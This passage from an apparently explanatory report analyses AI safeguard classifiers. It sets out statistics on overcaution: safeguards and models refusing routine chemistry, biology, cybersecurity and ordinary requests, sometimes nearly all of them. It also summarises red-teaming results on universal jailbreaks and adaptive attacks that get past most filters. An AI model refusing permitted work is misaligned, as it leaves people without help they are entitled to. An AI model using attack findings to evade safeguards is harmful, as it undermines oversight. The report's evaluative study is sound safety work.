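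No tester in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries therefore measures how hard a system is for paid testers to break, but a determined expert may still succeed.

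### Harmless chemistry and science questions

The extra refusals were concentrated in chemistry. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons version on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 points they added on ordinary traffic.

The rate was higher still for difficult questions. The classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. An expert's harmless question is more likely than a schoolchild's to use the vocabulary of dangerous chemistry, and a classifier needs more knowledge to distinguish it from a dangerous one.

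Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the high rate mainly reflects a classifier's limited ability and will fall as models improve. This is good evidence that better classifiers can avoid part of the overblocking. But exam questions are clearly harmless when read carefully, so a more capable classifier can learn to allow them. If attackers and researchers send the same wording, the overlap bound applies to a classifier of any size.

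Methods that use less compute may also refuse more of scientists' harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, although each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Their comparison of the four systems gives only the average refusal rate on production traffic, so it can't show whether scientists had more requests refused as robustness improved.

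### Biology and cybersecurity safeguards in use

Constitutional Classifiers originally covered a narrow set of weapons questions. In 2026 Anthropic applied similar classifiers to much broader fields, and false refusals increased as a result. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that Anthropic no longer considered it safe to block only a narrow set of biology questions, because it feared that well-funded attackers could get help with risky research by asking questions outside that set.

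In Anthropic's tests of the cybersecurity classifiers, outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief first trial. Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreaks. Anthropic said only that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in Cunningham's table, because it counts sessions instead of requests and the safeguards covered far more topics.

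Most of the biology safeguard's false alarms come from its breadth. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and in August 2026 it described the design as a line with a safety margin. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and a further band of very likely harmless requests that resemble dual-use ones. This extra band serves the same purpose as the wide margins of robust image classifiers, which also reduce accuracy when they are wider than necessary.

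Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. This update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content. The announcement includes no comparison of the old and new versions' resistance to jailbreaks, so some robustness may have been lost. Even so, such a large drop from a clearer policy and new training data suggests that many of the launch version's fallbacks were avoidable.

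False positives seem to be more common in cybersecurity. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates even on routine security work. It charges for some blocked requests in biology but not in cybersecurity because, it says, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic also has a safeguard, at first hidden from users, that covers some work on building advanced AI models. It had estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. When it decided to make the safeguard visible, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it adapted the classifiers to new threats.

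Independent tests found that models from several companies often refused routine biology tasks. BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues (2026), has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software in which it runs. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that the companies apply before the model starts to reason.

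A filter that refuses hazardous and harmless tasks equally often protects no better on this test than refusing at random. However, the hazardous tasks were deliberately hard to recognise, and the same filter might do much better on obvious ones. The test therefore measures performance close to the boundary between hazardous and harmless tasks, where false refusals and missed harm are both most likely.

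Researchers report the same problem. In LatchBio's post *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the bioengineer Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Expert interviews for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a report from the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), suggested that safeguards often restrict beneficial work. These accounts show that the problem affects working scientists, but not how often, or how many attacks the same safeguards stopped.

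### False refusals without robustness

Refusing more harmless requests does not guarantee more robustness. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, against attacks adapted to each safeguard. One attack was a large automated search, and the other was a much smaller attack in which a language model proposed the prompts. They measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones and on 400 prompts from OR-Bench. Without any safeguard, the model refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second.

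| Safeguard | Attack success, large search | Attack success, small attack | False refusals, matched prompts | False refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% | 17% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% | 25% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
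| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% | 86% |
| Separate guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% | 35% |

Five of the six safeguards other than the guard model barely changed the success of the large search. The middle-layer probe is the clearest case of a safeguard that raised false refusals, by 18 points on the matched prompts, without adding robustness. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the prompts that the search had adapted to it. The guard model caused the same number of false refusals but cut the success of the large search from 74% to 3%.

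The guard model's protection also depended on the attack. Against the smaller attack, the guard model reduced the success rate only from 22% to 19%, while the instruction that encourages refusal reduced it to 7%. An operator who had tested only against the large search would have overestimated the guard model and dismissed the instruction.

Combining the safeguards caused more false refusals than their separate results suggested. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60% of the matched set between them, but the full system refused 83%. The difference came from 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions, and the others then react to the changed text. On OR-Bench, the full system refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts.

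The full system held attack success to 2%, about the same as the guard model alone, so the other six safeguards added little protection. Without the guard model, those six still refused 82% of the matched harmless prompts, but 57% of the attacks succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated 47% from the separate tests, so those tests understated both attack success and refusals of harmless prompts.

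Both models in the study are small and old, so its figures are a poor guide to current commercial systems. The second, Llama 2, refused half of the matched harmless prompts before the researchers added any safeguard, and all of them with the full system. The figures still show that the rate of false refusals does not measure robustness.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared 11 defences on six small open models. They tested safety on XSTest's plain unsafe questions, without jailbreaks, so their results show how much the defences increase refusals of harmless questions but not how well they resist jailbreaks. Self-Defend, which examines a request before the model answers it, had the strongest effect. On Mistral-7B it cut the share of unsafe questions answered from 28% to 1% but raised full refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 0.4% to 80.8%.

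Other defences lowered accuracy with little or no safety benefit. PriorityGoal, an instruction to put safety first, lowered Qwen2-7B's score on school maths problems from 80% to 2%, and the model answered slightly more unsafe questions than before. On the three models tested, Llama Guard, a separate classifier from Meta, left maths scores almost unchanged but lowered scores on law questions from 24–31% to about 9% and on health questions from 42–53% to about 15%. The lowered scores were nearly identical on all three models, as they would be if the classifier blocked the same questions each time. Llama Guard reduced the share of unsafe questions that Mistral-7B answered only from 28% to 25.5%.

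Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend a filter for improbable text, called PPL, as a default for general assistants because it hardly affected exam scores. But PPL raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests in a public collection of conversations from 1.6–2.8% to 43–45%, and it cut at most 3.5 points from the share of unsafe questions answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter of the same type caused no extra false refusals, because they had set its threshold to block only 1% of ordinary instructions. PPL's many false refusals in the benchmark therefore probably came from a badly chosen threshold. Even with a better threshold, this type of filter stopped only attacks that contained improbable text, and the large search avoided it completely.
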